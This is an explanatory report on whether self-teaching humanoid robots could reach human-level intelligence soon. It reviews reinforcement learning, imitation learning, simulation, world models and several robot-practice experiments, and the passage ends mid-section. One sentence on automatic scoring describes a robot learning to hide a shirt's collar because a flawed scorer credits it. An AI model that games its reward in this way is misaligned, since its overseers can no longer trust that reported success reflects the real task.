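# Could self-teaching humanoid robots match or exceed human intelligence within a few years?

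## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A humanoid robot is built roughly like a person, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, though some models have wheels instead of legs. The main argument for this shape, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), is that people have designed the physical world around their own bodies, so a robot with a similar body should fit into it most easily. For most of the history of robotics, engineers programmed a robot's movements in advance. Increasingly, they train software on recorded or simulated experience instead.

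Some company leaders now say that such machines will soon be at least as intelligent as people. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI would soon be smarter than any human and, in a separate answer, that Tesla would sell humanoids able to do more or less anything their owners ask. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree Robotics, speaks of "self-evolving" robots, whose software other AI programs would write, test and improve. Commentators tend to combine these statements into the claim that humanoid robots that teach themselves will match or exceed human intelligence within a few years.

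### Four claims in one

The claim has four parts: the robot teaches itself, it has a humanoid body, its intelligence matches or exceeds that of people, and all of this happens by about 2031, if "a few years" means roughly 2027 to 2031.

Self-teaching comes in degrees. Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides* describes Unitree's plan, in which AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) search the research literature and write control code for the robot. They test and train that code in simulation, and the best results are checked before use on physical robots. A separate evaluation system then grades the outcome, with help from people where necessary, and the next round begins. Even if the whole loop worked, people would do some of the grading and presumably decide which skills were worth having. A sensible measure of self-teaching is therefore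 how much demonstrating, scoring and resetting people do for each new skill, and whether that amount is falling towards zero.

The body is easier to check, but "humanoid" is used for several kinds of robot. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, require a torso, a head and neck with sensors, two arms, two walking legs, and hands that can shift an object within their grip. A realistic face is optional. They have separate classes for a fixed upper body, for arms on a wheeled base (a mobile manipulator) and for a walking robot without dexterous hands. They ask researchers who test one of these partial bodies to label it and state how far the result applies to a full humanoid. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a two-metre "humanoid" called Reflex that has pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. Liu and colleagues would class it as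 a mobile manipulator.

Whether a robot is humanoid matters because much of the best evidence on robot skill comes from arms with simple grippers, fixed to a bench or a wheeled base. Such an arm cannot fall over, and a two-fingered gripper has far fewer joints to control than a hand. A method that works on the arm may well work on a humanoid too, but researchers have to show that it does.

Some parts of the claim could prove true while others prove false. An AI program could reason better than every living mathematician while no robot could clean an unfamiliar kitchen. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* makes a similar contrast between the mathematical work of language models and robots that still struggle to fold a bedsheet. A robot could also become very capable because thousands of people spent years showing it what to do, in which case the forecast about ability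 would be right but the one about self-teaching would be wrong. Or a robot could teach itself from scratch but learn only to walk over rubble.

The full claim requires all four parts to be true, so it cannot be more probable than its least probable part. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 50% chance that robots will teach themselves by 2031 and a 20% chance that robots will match people at physical work by then. The chance of both is at most 20%. It would be 10% if the two were independent, but they probably are not, since better learning methods would help with both. Failure on one part may matter very little in practice, however. A wheeled machine with pincers that could do any job in a house would be as important as one with legs, even though it would not strictly be a humanoid.

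### How a robot could learn to unload a dishwasher

Suppose a robot has to unload a dishwasher full of clean plates, bowls and glasses. Under the older approach, an engineer builds a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings and designs a controller for the task. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as efficient in structured, predictable settings but slow to adapt, because a new situation requires new programming. It is poorly suited to unloading a dishwasher because the arrangement of the dishes changes from load to load.

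The alternative is to learn a policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Many times a second, the policy takes in camera images, joint angles and perhaps the pressure on the fingers, and outputs a small movement, such as shifting slightly left, closing the grip or lifting. When roboticists say a robot learns, they usually mean that training adjusts the numbers inside its policy.

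One source of training experience is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator might wear a headset and move the robot's arms with hand controllers, from across the room or from another country. Teleoperation gets chores such as putting away the dishes done, and some companies may find that good enough to sell. The robot also records what its cameras see and how its arms move. Roboticists call the record of one task, including the observations, actions and outcome, an episode. On video, a teleoperated robot can look exactly like one that runs on its own policy, so viewers need to know which one they are watching.

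Imitation learning trains a policy to copy such demonstrations. Given the images from one moment in a recording, the policy should output nearly the same movement the operator made then. The weakness is that the recordings don't show how to handle situations no operator faced, such as a wet plate sliding sideways in a new way.

In reinforcement learning, the robot improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, such as one point for each item that reaches the right shelf and minus ten for each breakage. The robot varies its movements, and training makes those that earned more points more likely. It may find a quicker way to stack bowls than anyone showed it. But someone has to write the reward, check that the bowl is on the right shelf, sweep up the pieces and reload the dishwasher. If people have to check, clean up and reload after every attempt, the robot is teaching itself only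 in a limited sense.

Much of this practice therefore takes place in simulation, where a computer program calculates how a virtual robot and virtual crockery would move. The robot can drop ten thousand virtual glasses overnight, and nobody has to reset the scene by hand. Problems arise in simulation-to-real transfer, when engineers put the policy on a physical robot and the real rack is bent or the real glasses are slippery. According to Stanford University's review, simulations tend to favour situations their makers have already prepared for. Hindustan Times reports that Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at the chip maker Nvidia, calls one result the "blind gymnast" problem, in which the robot performs a practised routine superbly until it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child.

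A world model is a model that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after an action, unlike an ordinary simulator, whose rules programmers write by hand. Given a picture of the rack and a proposed tug on a plate, it might generate the next second of video, showing the plate coming free or the neighbouring glass toppling. A robot can use such predictions to compare possible actions before it moves, or to practise in simulation. The predictions become unreliable when the situation differs too much from the recordings, so a world model trained only on recordings of plates may make poor predictions about a cheese grater.

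Finally, the robot has to understand what its owner wants. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowls in the left-hand cupboard", and outputs robot movements. According to Psiris and colleagues, between roughly 2018 and 2021 researchers used language and vision models to recognise objects and translate requests into goals, but left the movement to a separate, hand-engineered controller. Later systems combined these steps in one network.

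These terms overlap. A vision-language-action model is one kind of policy, and a company might train it by imitation on teleoperated episodes, then improve it with reinforcement learning inside a world model. Readers told only that a robot "learned" to unload a dishwasher can't tell how much it taught itself or how many people it took to train it.

### Three meanings of human intelligence

"Human-level intelligence" here means doing as well as skilled people across nearly all tasks. The difficulty is deciding which tasks to count, and whether to measure intelligence by tasks at all.

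On the narrowest reading, only intellectual work counts. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal for measuring artificial general intelligence, *A Definition of AGI* (2025)

 takes as its yardstick what a well-educated individual can do, and deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews other definitions, among them a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel whose top level is the full range of human cognitive tasks. A program on a distant server could meet this standard, and connecting it to a humanoid would add nothing. An observation that would settle the matter is a blind comparison. Examiners set fresh assignments, some of them weeks long, from a wide range of desk occupations; experienced practitioners and the program both do them; and judges who do not know which is which rate the program's work at least as highly in nearly every occupation.

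Including physical work makes the standard much harder to meet. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AGI" for a system that can solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable people. To test for it, an independent body could send one model of robot, with no remote operator, into a hundred homes and workplaces that its makers had never seen. The robot would cook, clean, repair and assemble for several weeks, and skilled people would do the same jobs in the same places. The claim would hold if the robot matched them on success, speed and breakages in nearly all of the work.

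On a third reading, an intelligent machine is one that can learn any new task as fast as a person. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) discusses how hard it is to separate skill from intelligence, in humans as well as machines. A robot that had mastered a thousand chores after a month's training on each would be very skilled, but it would still learn more slowly than a new kitchen assistant who picks up an unfamiliar chore in an afternoon. To test this reading, examiners would invent tasks after the robot's training had ended, give the robot and a human novice the same instructions, the same few demonstrations and the same practice time, and compare how quickly each improved. They would have to decide beforehand whether "as fast as a person" refers to hours on the clock or hours of practice. The choice might reverse the result, because a thousand robots that pool their experience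 can collect a thousand hours of practice in one hour.

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether a machine could meet the intellectual standard without a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that general intelligence requires a body, partly because humans and other animals, the only examples everyone agrees on, have one. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) holds that symbols need a consistent connection to some reality outside themselves, and that a digital agent can have this without any presence in physical space. The argument from animals seems weaker, since examples of intelligence with a body don't rule out intelligence without one. The tests above measure performance, so if a program passed the desk-work comparison, the result would count whichever side is right.

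### What each kind of evidence can establish

A company's video shows that a robot did something at least once. It rarely shows how many attempts came before, and doing a task every time is much harder than doing it once. A robot that handles each item correctly 99% of the time would empty a 40-item dishwasher without a mistake in only about 67% of loads (0.99^40, if errors are independent).

Laboratory experiments are the best evidence on whether self-teaching works and how much human help it needs, because researchers count the failures and can compare a robot trained by one method with the same robot trained by another. Researchers can also directly test generalisation, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were absent from training. These experiments usually involve narrow tasks and few trials. With only ten attempts, a robot that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed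 every time in about one of every eighteen sets of trials.

In public contests and independent tests, the company doesn't choose the task or the footage. Teams can still prepare for an event they know is coming, and winning a running medal is little evidence that a robot can handle dishes. It also matters a great deal whether the rules allow remote control.

Only putting robots to work can show whether they keep running for months in a dusty building and whether customers find them worth the money. A useful measure is the intervention rate, which is how often a person must step in per hour or per task. Production totals are much less informative, since buyers may want robots for research or entertainment. The absence of robots from workplaces also doesn't prove that they lack ability. *Defining AI Agents* discusses a 2023 framework in which Morris and colleagues reject deployment as a criterion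 for general intelligence, because law, ethics and safety can hold back a system that is technically ready.

Progress in AI software is direct evidence about how well robots could do intellectual work. It is indirect evidence about physical work, and its strength depends on how much better reasoning improves a robot's movements. Faster computers alone will not remove some physical limits, such as joint wear and the scarcity of robot data. These limits are a poor basis for predicting when robots will match humans, because engineers may find ways around them.

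Forecasts are evidence of what informed people believe. Some forecasters know of unpublished work, which may make their forecasts more accurate, while others sell robots, which may bias them. Surveys also define "human-level" in their own ways, so two forecasts with different dates may not disagree. One way to check forecasts is to look at how often similar predictions came true on time. The result depends heavily on the reference class, meaning which past predictions one treats as similar. Predictions about self-driving cars could lead to quite different conclusions about a kitchen robot than predictions about language models.

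## Experiments with robots that improve through their own practice

Researchers have measured robots improving through their own practice on tasks from folding shirts to tightening screws. People still do much of the work, and how much depends largely on whether the robot practises in a simulator, in the physical world or inside a learned world model.

### How reinforcement learning works

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The policy repeatedly receives an observation, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs an action. The training program then records a reward, given by a rule or by a person watching, and from time to time updates the policy to earn more reward.

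The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and E means the average over all the ways an attempt might turn out. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. *Learn to Teach* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective to train a robot to walk. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a robot to drive screws and plug in cables.

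Suppose a robot earns 1 point only when a plate is safely in the rack. A quick method takes 10 steps and works 60% of the time, while a careful one takes 30 steps and works 90% of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the quick method is worth 0.6 × 0.99^10, or about 0.54, and the careful one 0.9 × 0.99^30, or about 0.67, so training will favour the careful method. With γ = 0.95, the values become 0.36 and 0.19, and training will favour the quick one. The engineer's choice of γ therefore helps determine how often the robot fails.

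A reward given only at the end of an attempt is easy to define but hard to learn from. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second for 20 seconds makes a thousand decisions before anyone marks the attempt as a success or a failure, and most of them have little to do with the result. Many systems therefore train a second network, called a value function or critic, to estimate at any moment how well the attempt is likely to end. If the estimate rises after an action, the action probably helped. Researchers call the size of the rise the action's advantage.

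### Walking and football in simulation

People don't have to do the scoring and resetting in simulation, but nobody knows the exact properties of the real robot and floor. Engineers deal with this through domain randomisation, which means varying simulated properties such as friction, the weight of the robot's limbs and sensor noise from run to run. A policy that works across all these variations has a good chance of working on the real robot too.

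Randomisation also makes learning harder, because the policy has to act without knowing which version of the world it is in. A common remedy is to train two policies. The teacher receives exact information that only a simulator can provide, such as the shape of the ground under each foot. The student receives only what the real robot's sensors would report, and learns to copy the teacher's actions. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) used this method to train a four-legged robot. The same student network failed to learn to balance and walk when it was trained directly, with the same reward but no teacher. Choosing practice terrain at random also worked poorly, because much of it was too difficult for the policy to learn anything, so the researchers had the program adjust the difficulty as the robot improved.

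Wu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology made this procedure less wasteful. Engineers usually train the teacher first, discard its practice data, and then have the student practise from the beginning. In *Learn to Teach*, both learn in one loop. The simulator stores each moment of the teacher's practice in two versions, one exact and one with sensor noise. The teacher trains on the exact version and the student on the noisy one, so the student never has to practise. The noise rises gradually from zero to the intended level. Wu and colleagues applied the method to standard simulated benchmarks and to walking with Cassie, a two-legged robot without arms. They report that the student performs about as well as one trained in two stages.

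The method mostly saves computing time. People still write the reward, choose the range of noise and decide how quickly to increase it. In a second version, the program infers the reward from expert demonstrations, which people have to supply instead.

Self-play also means that people don't have to design harder and harder exercises. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated* (2026) describes an experiment in which the robotics company Skild AI had its model S1 play simulated football against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. The only objective at this stage was to score goals, but according to Skild, the model also learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall, and the first signs of passing appeared in games with four players. The company says the resulting policy can play against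 people and other robots on a real floor, and its footage shows a Unitree G1 humanoid doing so.

Before self-play began, S1 was already a pretrained model and had practised dribbling and kicking in drills that each had their own reward and a human movement as a reference. The figure of 140 years is less extraordinary than it sounds, because ten thousand matches running side by side at normal speed would accumulate that much play in about five days. Skild has not said how many matches ran in parallel or how long the training took, and Humanoids Daily reports no match results, success rates or falls per hour. The results, which all come from the company, are some evidence that a humanoid trained mainly in simulation can play real football, but they don't show how well it plays. Google DeepMind had already published a simpler version in 2024, in which physical miniature humanoids played one-on-one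 football after learning it in simulation.

### Why simulation helps walking more than handling

Simulated and real physics tend to differ when objects touch. *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), notes that physics simulators reproduce contact and dynamics only approximately. The approximation is often good enough for walking. A walking robot touches the world mainly through two fairly stiff feet, on ground that mostly stays still. There are few important unknowns, such as friction, slope and load, so engineers can vary all of them. A foot that lands a centimetre off target rarely causes a fall, and the policy can correct on the next step.

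A shirt is much harder to simulate because it can crumple in practically unlimited ways, and each fold affects where the next one forms. Whether a wet glass slips depends on the film of water on it, the wear on the robot's fingertips and the exact force of the grip. Randomisation is little help if the simulator leaves out the effect that matters. An engineer can try a thousand values for friction, but if the program can't represent the film of water, the robot will spend its simulated years practising on a glass that doesn't behave like a real wet one.

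Handling also leaves less room for error. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, a robot holds an electric screwdriver 10 centimetres from its tip and must drive a screw with a 3-millimetre thread. If the gripper tilts by one degree, the tip moves about 1.7 millimetres, enough to miss. A simulator that is slightly wrong about how the tool shifts in the grip could therefore produce a movement that fails almost every time on the real screw.

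### Practice on physical robots

Physical practice avoids these errors because the robot handles real shirts. It is slow, though, and someone usually has to unfold the shirt before the next attempt.

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported one of the most detailed experiments of this kind. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The robot had two arms fixed in place, with simple two-fingered grippers, one camera between the arms and one on each wrist, so it is not a humanoid by the stricter definitions.

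RECAP starts with a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then trains it further on demonstrations of the particular task. The robot then tries the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake. RECAP trains a value function on all these recordings to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. The reward subtracts one point for every step and a large number for a failure, so training favours fast, successful attempts.

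The final step lets the policy learn from poor attempts without copying them. The training program labels each recorded action as having a positive or negative advantage, and the policy learns to produce both kinds, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is deployed, the policy always receives the positive label. The training program labels all human corrections positive, on the assumption that experts make good corrections.

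Amin and colleagues gave robots no corrections while they practised folding T-shirts and shorts. Four robots made 300 attempts between them in each of two rounds. The success rate was above 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robots faster. Overall, successful folds per hour rose by about half. Assembling cardboard boxes took 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with expert interventions in each round. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within ten minutes about 90% of the time. For making espresso and folding a wider range of clothes, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures.

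One smaller experiment tested whether practice could remove a specific fault. The robot had to fold a single orange T-shirt, always laid flat in the same awkward position with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or extra demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that practice can remove a known fault, but little evidence of how the robot would handle an unfamiliar shirt. In a separate demonstration, the company's robot folded new items in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

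In 2026 the company reported a much quicker way to practise the hardest seconds of a task. Xu and colleagues left the large model unchanged and trained two small networks on top of it. One adjusts the large model's proposed movements, and the other estimates how well the movements will turn out. Training penalises adjustments that stray too far from the proposal, so the robot refines something that nearly works instead of searching at random. The first network also outputs ten movements at a time, which makes it easier to work out which decisions mattered. Two rival methods that output one movement at a time failed to learn to plug in an Ethernet cable.

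The team gave the robot one to ten hours of demonstrations for each of four tasks, followed by 400 to 1,000 practice attempts. The recorded practice lasted between 15 minutes and 5 hours, not counting resets and other delays. On the hardest task, driving the screw, success rose from 20% to 65%. The researchers tested the critical phase of each task 50 times, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be luck. Success rates were lower when the robot also had to pick up the tools and get into position, because earlier mistakes carried over into the final step.

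The Ethernet experiment is the clearest case of a robot learning something nobody had shown it. The original policy approached the socket, backed off and tried again. After practice, the robot pushed the plug in smoothly, and if it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug until it went in. Xu and colleagues found no such wiggling in the demonstrations. Half of the attempts after practice were faster than the fastest expert demonstration. The wiggling depends on the slight give in the plug and socket, which a simulator could easily get wrong. These figures, like those for RECAP, come from the company that built the system, and its own operators judged which attempts succeeded.

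Other groups have spread the practice across many robots. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), whose contributors include the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, 16 two-armed robots shared one policy and practised eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs that took three to five minutes. The policy reached an average success rate of 95% and improved most on the long jobs. It learned both from the robots' own attempts and from people's interventions during the practice.

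*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with up to 96 robots and less help from people. When a robot fails, the training program takes up to three seconds of that robot's recording from shortly before the recording ends. It then searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments when the scene and the robot's posture looked similar, and trains the policy more often on what those robots did next. The method is in effect imitation learning in which robots provide the examples, and the policy never copies the failed actions.

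The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had taken no part in collecting the training data. Success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. On packaging a phone, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 attempts to 2. Larger fleets generally did better when each robot practised for the same length of time. Across the fleet, a robot or its equipment developed a fault every 22 minutes on average, but the stoppages took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

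Experts had supplied demonstrations and corrections to produce the starting policy, but none corrected the robots during this stage. People still marked every attempt and reset every scene, and that work grows with the number of robots. To use invented numbers, if an attempt takes three minutes and marking and resetting take another half minute, one person could look after seven robots, and 96 robots would need about fourteen people.

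Such practice has mostly produced specialists in one task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a later general-purpose model that, according to the company, matches single-task models on a wide range of tasks. If independent tests confirm this, robots might need separate practice for far fewer tasks.

### Practice inside a learned world model

A policy can also practise on the predictions of a world model, while a scoring program turns each predicted outcome into a reward. This could help with soft and slippery objects, because a world model could learn how cloth behaves, for example, from recordings of real cloth, even if no programmer can write down the rules.

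However, world models become less reliable over longer predictions. If a model has a 98% chance of predicting each second without a serious error, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 30% chance of predicting a whole minute without one (0.98^60). Reinforcement learning can add to the problem because it favours whatever earns the most reward, including moves that work only because the model is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a glass will stay upright when the gripper lets go early, the policy will learn to let go early. Engineers therefore need to try the policy on a physical robot, record its new failures and retrain the world model on them.

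Zhou and colleagues cite RISE, a 2026 system, as an example of a world model used only as a training environment. They don't count such practice as physical self-improvement if the gains rest on the model's predictions alone, because only the real world shows what a robot's actions do. They do, however, count practice in an ordinary physics simulator. This distinction is debatable, since a simulator that simulates cloth poorly may be less accurate than a world model trained on thousands of videos of cloth. Success rates on a physical robot before and after practice would be a fairer test of both methods.

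The practice itself can run without people, but people first have to collect the recordings, often by teleoperation, define the reward, and choose the situations in which practice begins. They also supervise the trials on the real robot.

### How self-taught the robots are

In all these experiments, people chose the task, such as folding shirts, defined success and decided how long the training should run. They also set the safety limits, including the penalty that keeps a movement close to the original proposal and the operator who can take over.

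The experiments differ in what people did while the robot practised. In the table below, "automatic" means that a program scored and reset the attempts, "supervised" means that people did, and "coached" means that people also sometimes took control to show the robot what it should have done.

| Experiment | What people supplied beforehand | What people did during practice | Type of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
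| Simulated walking, Wu and colleagues | A reward or expert demonstrations; the range of sensor noise | No routine work | Automatic |
| Football self-play, Humanoids Daily | A pretrained model; drills with rewards and human references | No routine work | Automatic |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues | Demonstrations | Scored and reset attempts | Supervised |
| Assembling boxes, Amin and colleagues | Demonstrations | Scored, reset and corrected attempts | Coached |
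| Screws, zip ties and plugs, Xu and colleagues | 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task | Scored attempts, chose when the practised part began, sometimes took over | Coached |
| Eight tasks on 16 robots, *Learning while Deploying* | A pretrained model | Intervened in some attempts | Coached |
| Five tasks on up to 96 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Demonstrations and corrections | Scored and reset attempts | Supervised |

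Fully automatic practice has so far gone furthest in simulation, where robots have learned to walk and play football. The most impressive results in handling objects needed human help throughout. That help does not appear to have fallen steadily over the past year. The 96 robots in the October 2026 experiment practised without corrections, but so did the shirt-folding robots of November 2025. The main advance in the later experiment was that far more robots could learn together.

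Scoring and resetting should be easier to automate than demonstrating. A model that recognises a folded shirt in a picture could score most attempts, and a robot might learn to unfold the shirt to reset the task. Both Physical Intelligence papers list automatic scoring as a direction for future work. Scoring mistakes could spoil the training, though, because a robot that gets credit for hiding the collar under the shirt will learn to do that.

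### Robots that improve how they learn

In the experiments above, the robot got better but its training method stayed the same. Some researchers want robots to improve the training method too. Zhou and colleagues call this physical recursive self-improvement. They distinguish the system that carries out tasks (models, memory, skills and control code) from the procedure that improves it. For the improvement to be recursive, the procedure must also change itself, and each new version must produce better improvements than the last.

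This test is demanding because a robot may improve simply by practicing more. Suppose its success rate rises from 60% to 70% in one month and to 78% in the next. To show that its training procedure had improved, researchers would have to start the old and new procedures from the same 60% policy, with the same data and number of attempts. If the old one reached 70% again and the new one reached 78%, the new procedure would be better. Zhou and colleagues also require the gains to hold across several tasks, and they want an independent evaluator to measure them with tests that the robot can neither train on nor alter.

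One grading scale for these systems runs from L0 to L5. A system at L1 improves its performance on one task by itself, and at L2 it also changes its training procedure for that task. L3 and L4 match L1 and L2, except that the gains carry over to new tasks. A task counts as new only if it involves a new sequence of skills, so opening a closed cabinet and then picking up a cup counts, but picking up the cup from a different shelf doesn't. L5 requires proof that each new version of the training procedure improves the robot more than the one before.

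Any system that needs people to intervene or label attempts while it improves is at L0, so RECAP and the 96-robot fleet would be at L0 despite their high success rates. Skild's self-play might reach L1 if before-and-after scores confirmed the improvement. It would go no higher, because the training method stayed fixed and football is a single task. Unitree's plan for AI agents that write and test control code would become recursive only if the agents also got better at writing and testing it.

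Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the work they surveyed demonstrates physical recursive self-improvement, although several projects have demonstrated parts of it. Eureka, a system from 2024, automatically writes and revises reward functions. It did this separately for each of 29 tasks, and its developers tested each result on the task it was written for. ENPIRE, from 2026, revises the code that trains a robot to insert a pin, and its training and testing also used a single task. ASPIRE, also from 2026, built a library of guidance from short simulated tasks, which improved its performance on longer tasks it had not practised. The library improves how the robot performs tasks but does not change the training procedure.

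*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which a humanoid evolves by itself if it learns from experience, keeps what it has learned and has some way of starting the process on its own. Experience can include human feedback, so a robot that people sometimes correct might still qualify. Even so, the paper finds that in most current humanoid systems the policy stays the same after deployment, while the tasks, the surroundings and the robot's own joints change.

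Nguyen and colleagues include the body among the things a robot could update. A modest update would be recalibrating when a motor wears out or a sensor drifts. A more ambitious one would be changing its physical design, for instance by giving itself a different hand. A robot that builds other robots on an assembly line does neither. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing safety methods largely overlook changes to the body, and that no benchmark exists for humanoids that keep improving after deployment. They propose measuring how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, what goes wrong while it is changing and whether it becomes less safe.

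Physical testing also limits how fast a robot could improve its own training. To tell reliably whether a change had raised success from 90% to 93%, a team would need roughly 1,350 test attempts with each version, using the usual standards of 80% power and a 5% significance level. At three minutes an attempt, one robot would need nearly 70 hours per version, before counting resets or the training itself. A fleet of 96 robots could test each version in about 45 minutes, which could make this kind of research far more practical, provided that people no longer have to reset every scene.

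## Experiments on learning from demonstrations and coping with new situations

Almost every robot that learned to handle objects through practice had first copied people. Much of a robot's ability to deal with an unfamiliar mug, kitchen or instruction also comes from copying people, and researchers have tested how well skills learned this way apply to new situations.

### How imitation learning works

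People record demonstrations by teleoperating the robot or by doing the task themselves with a hand-held gripper. A training program fits a policy to the recordings, and the robot then runs that policy on its own.

In its simplest form, training minimises the average squared difference between the policy's movements and the demonstrator's:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is the observation at the i-th recorded moment, aᵢ is the demonstrator's action, N is the number of recorded moments, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 10 millimetres to the left and the policy outputs 8 millimetres, that moment adds 4 to the sum.

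This loss measures errors only in situations the demonstrators encountered. Once the robot runs the policy, each movement affects what it sees next. If it drifts a centimetre to the right while reaching for a glass, its camera may show a view that no demonstration contains. The next movement is likely to be worse, and the robot drifts further.

In an invented example, a task takes 500 decisions and the policy has a 1-in-5,000 chance of a slip at each one. If the robot always recovers at once, it makes 0.1 bad decisions per attempt on average. If it never recovers, every decision after the first slip is bad too, and the average rises to about 24. For a task twice as long, the averages are 0.2 and about 94. Real policies fall somewhere between these two cases. In general, with T decisions and a slip probability of ε, the average is εT for a policy that always recovers at once and roughly εT²/2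 for one that never does, as long as εT is small.

Demonstrations of recovery are therefore particularly valuable, and an expert can provide them by taking over after the robot makes a mistake. Another remedy is to make fewer decisions. Many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. π0.7, the general-purpose model from Physical Intelligence, outputs 50 movements at a time, or one second's worth on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new chunk, so 500 movements take between 20 and 34 decisions. However, the robot reacts later to anything that happens between decisions.

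### How a vision-language-action model is built

*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the current interest in these models to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a large model that already handled text and images and trained it to output robot actions directly.

π0.7 starts from Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), pretrained on images and text. Physical Intelligence adds an "action expert", a smaller network of 860 million parameters that reads the large network's internal signals and outputs movements. The company then trains both networks on robot recordings, videos of people doing tasks, and material from the web. Nvidia's GR00T N1 and Figure's Helix, both introduced in early 2025, also pair a vision-language network with a faster network that produces movements.

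π0.7's action expert uses flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into a plausible movement over several small steps. Different noise can lead to different routes, so if half the demonstrators went round a cup on the left and half on the right, the robot takes one of those routes. Minimising squared error would instead produce the average of their movements, which would run straight into the cup.

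The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company credits the training recipe more than this architecture. The training data include clumsy demonstrations, failures and attempts by earlier models, including models improved through reinforcement learning. Annotators mark mistakes and score the quality of each recording from 1 to 5. π0.7 receives these labels and the recording's length as part of its instructions. When the robot works, the instructions always specify top quality, no mistakes and a fast time.

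π0.7 owes its match with single-task models partly to this recipe. On laundry, boxes and espresso, its performance fell when the company left out either the labels or the attempts by earlier models. Practice by specialised robots can thus become training material for a general one, although people still have to annotate it.

### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining on images and text helps a robot recognise things and understand requests. Physical Intelligence gave robots unusual requests, such as to pick up "an object I would use to eat soup". Its π0.7 model did better than its predecessors, and better still when a separate image-generating model gave it a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

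For vision, pretraining can be decisive. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes trained a robot to pour water. The policy scored 0.90 out of 1 when its vision network had been pretrained on a large collection of images and was then adjusted during training on the task. With the same network, it scored 0.03 without pretraining and 0.00 when the pretrained network was kept fixed.

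Photographs and text contain little information about how hard to squeeze a tomato, so some companies also pretrain their models on records of physical activity. Generalist, a robotics company, collected more than half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore during everyday activities. According to *Il robot che ha piegato 200 scatole di fila senza sbagliare una* (Bai, 2026), the company's GEN-1 model then needed about one hour of robot data for each new task and succeeded 99% of the time on average. The previous model, GEN-0, succeeded 64% of the time, and a model without pretraining 19%. These are the company's own figures, for a small set of fairly simple tasks.

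*Physical AI* describes a more modest result from a 2026 study in which the evaluators didn't know which policy they were testing. Pretraining cut the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five, but results were mixed when the robots received no further training on the task.

Many users still need that further training. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets developers upload their own recordings and tune the company's latest models on them. Physical Intelligence reports that in an earlier test with its π0.6 model, adding laundry recordings from a partner, Weave, to the pretraining data cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Even with training on many other tasks, the model gained much from data about the actual job.

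### One thousand tasks from one demonstration each

In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues at Imperial College London taught a single robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks by showing it each task once. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours, or about a minute per task. Three earlier large imitation projects needed an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task.

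The method divides a task into an alignment phase, in which the robot moves its gripper into position beside the object, and an interaction phase, in which it manipulates the object, for example by turning a tap. When given an instruction, the program searches its recordings for the same skill and picks the recording whose object best matches the new one in shape and position. It estimates how the new object is rotated relative to the recorded one, moves the gripper to the corresponding place and replays the recorded movement.

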